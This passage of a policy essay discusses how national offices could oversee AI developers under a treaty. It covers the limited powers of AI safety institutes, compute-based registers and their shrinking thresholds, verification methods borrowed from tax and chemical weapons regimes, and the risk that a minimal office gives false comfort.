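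The institutes have little legal power. Developers have often reported to them voluntarily, and the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that basis. The British institute began in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator. An institute in that position can ask for a model, but it has no power to demand one, enter a data centre or issue fines.

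Their staff are also a partial match. The work that most needs people who understand models is handling alerts and reviewing training runs, which together take 4,000 hours, or 2.5 of the 23 posts in the full set. The other posts are for escorts, registrars, lawyers, security officers and people who can trace a shipment of chips, who probably fit better in a customs service or an existing regulator.

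A government could give an institute the missing powers by law, but developers might then become less open with it. A company may hesitate to volunteer a worrying test result to a research body that can also refer the company to a prosecutor. The IAEA keeps its advisory missions apart from its inspections for a similar reason. Still, voluntary openness is a weak foundation for a treaty, since a developer can withdraw it when the results are bad.

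A host state would probably do best to keep the institute as technical adviser to a separate authority that has the legal powers. The British defence laboratory at Porton Down does this for chemical inspections. The institute would still have to be on the list of people to call, and the Australian institute was not in September 2026.

Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal for regional institutes to serve countries without their own. These could help a small national authority with a technical question a few times a year, but they could not keep its register or prosecute companies in its country.

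### Objections to a small office

The first objection is that AI is harder to account for than nuclear material. Chips are easier in one way, because each can carry a serial number and a count of them has no measurement error. Models are much harder, because anyone with access to the weights can copy them without removing the original. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers have openly released the weights of many of them, which no register could bring back under control.

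A register can still show where somebody could train a large new model, because frontier training needs thousands of chips. But its size threshold will become outdated as training methods improve. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²² (10²⁴ ÷ 27) after three years. Sixteen H100 chips could then train it in 27 days instead of two years, at a site too small to be registered.

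The threshold therefore has to fall over time. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty body change it immediately in an emergency, and the change could stand for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. National law should refer to the treaty's current threshold rather than copy the number. Many states have been slow to update the lists in their chemical weapons laws, and they would have much less time to update an AI threshold.

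Developers also know far more than any regulator about their own systems. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail. The company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. About a week of that search costs roughly as much as the imaginary host state's whole authority would in a year. The authority could not close that gap with better pay or a few more experts.

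A national office can do its work even if it knows less than the developers it oversees. Tax inspectors know less about a company's business than its accountants do, so they rely on record-keeping requirements, penalties for false statements, and information from third parties. An AI office could compare a developer's declaration with the cloud company's report of how much computing power the developer used. Scher and colleagues would add protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell an inspector that a declaration is false. None of these measures helps with an incident the developer has not noticed, and OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

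The objection best supported by the chemical weapons record is that a minimal office may give false comfort. Other governments could see a named authority and a punctual declaration and assume that somebody is supervising AI in that country, when one official is only forwarding a list. Syria had a National Authority for more than a decade while its declaration was false. Light duties might make this worse, because a government could point to its compliance when critics asked for a real regulator.

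A treaty can reduce the danger by specifying exactly what each level proves. The treaty body could state that a light office shows only that a country can receive a warning and has listed the sites it knows about. It could draw no conclusion about a state with no current register, as the IAEA does for states with the old small quantities protocol. It could also test the contact function with little effort by sending an unannounced message in the early hours of a weekday and recording how long the reply takes.

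Testing whether a full office can supervise a developer is much harder. Trager and colleagues would judge states partly by results, as the Financial Action Task Force does. This intergovernmental body against money laundering assesses countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their laws. But there is no agreement yet on what good results look like for AI. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. For now, an assessor could therefore establish that the office had carried out its checks, but not that the model was harmless.
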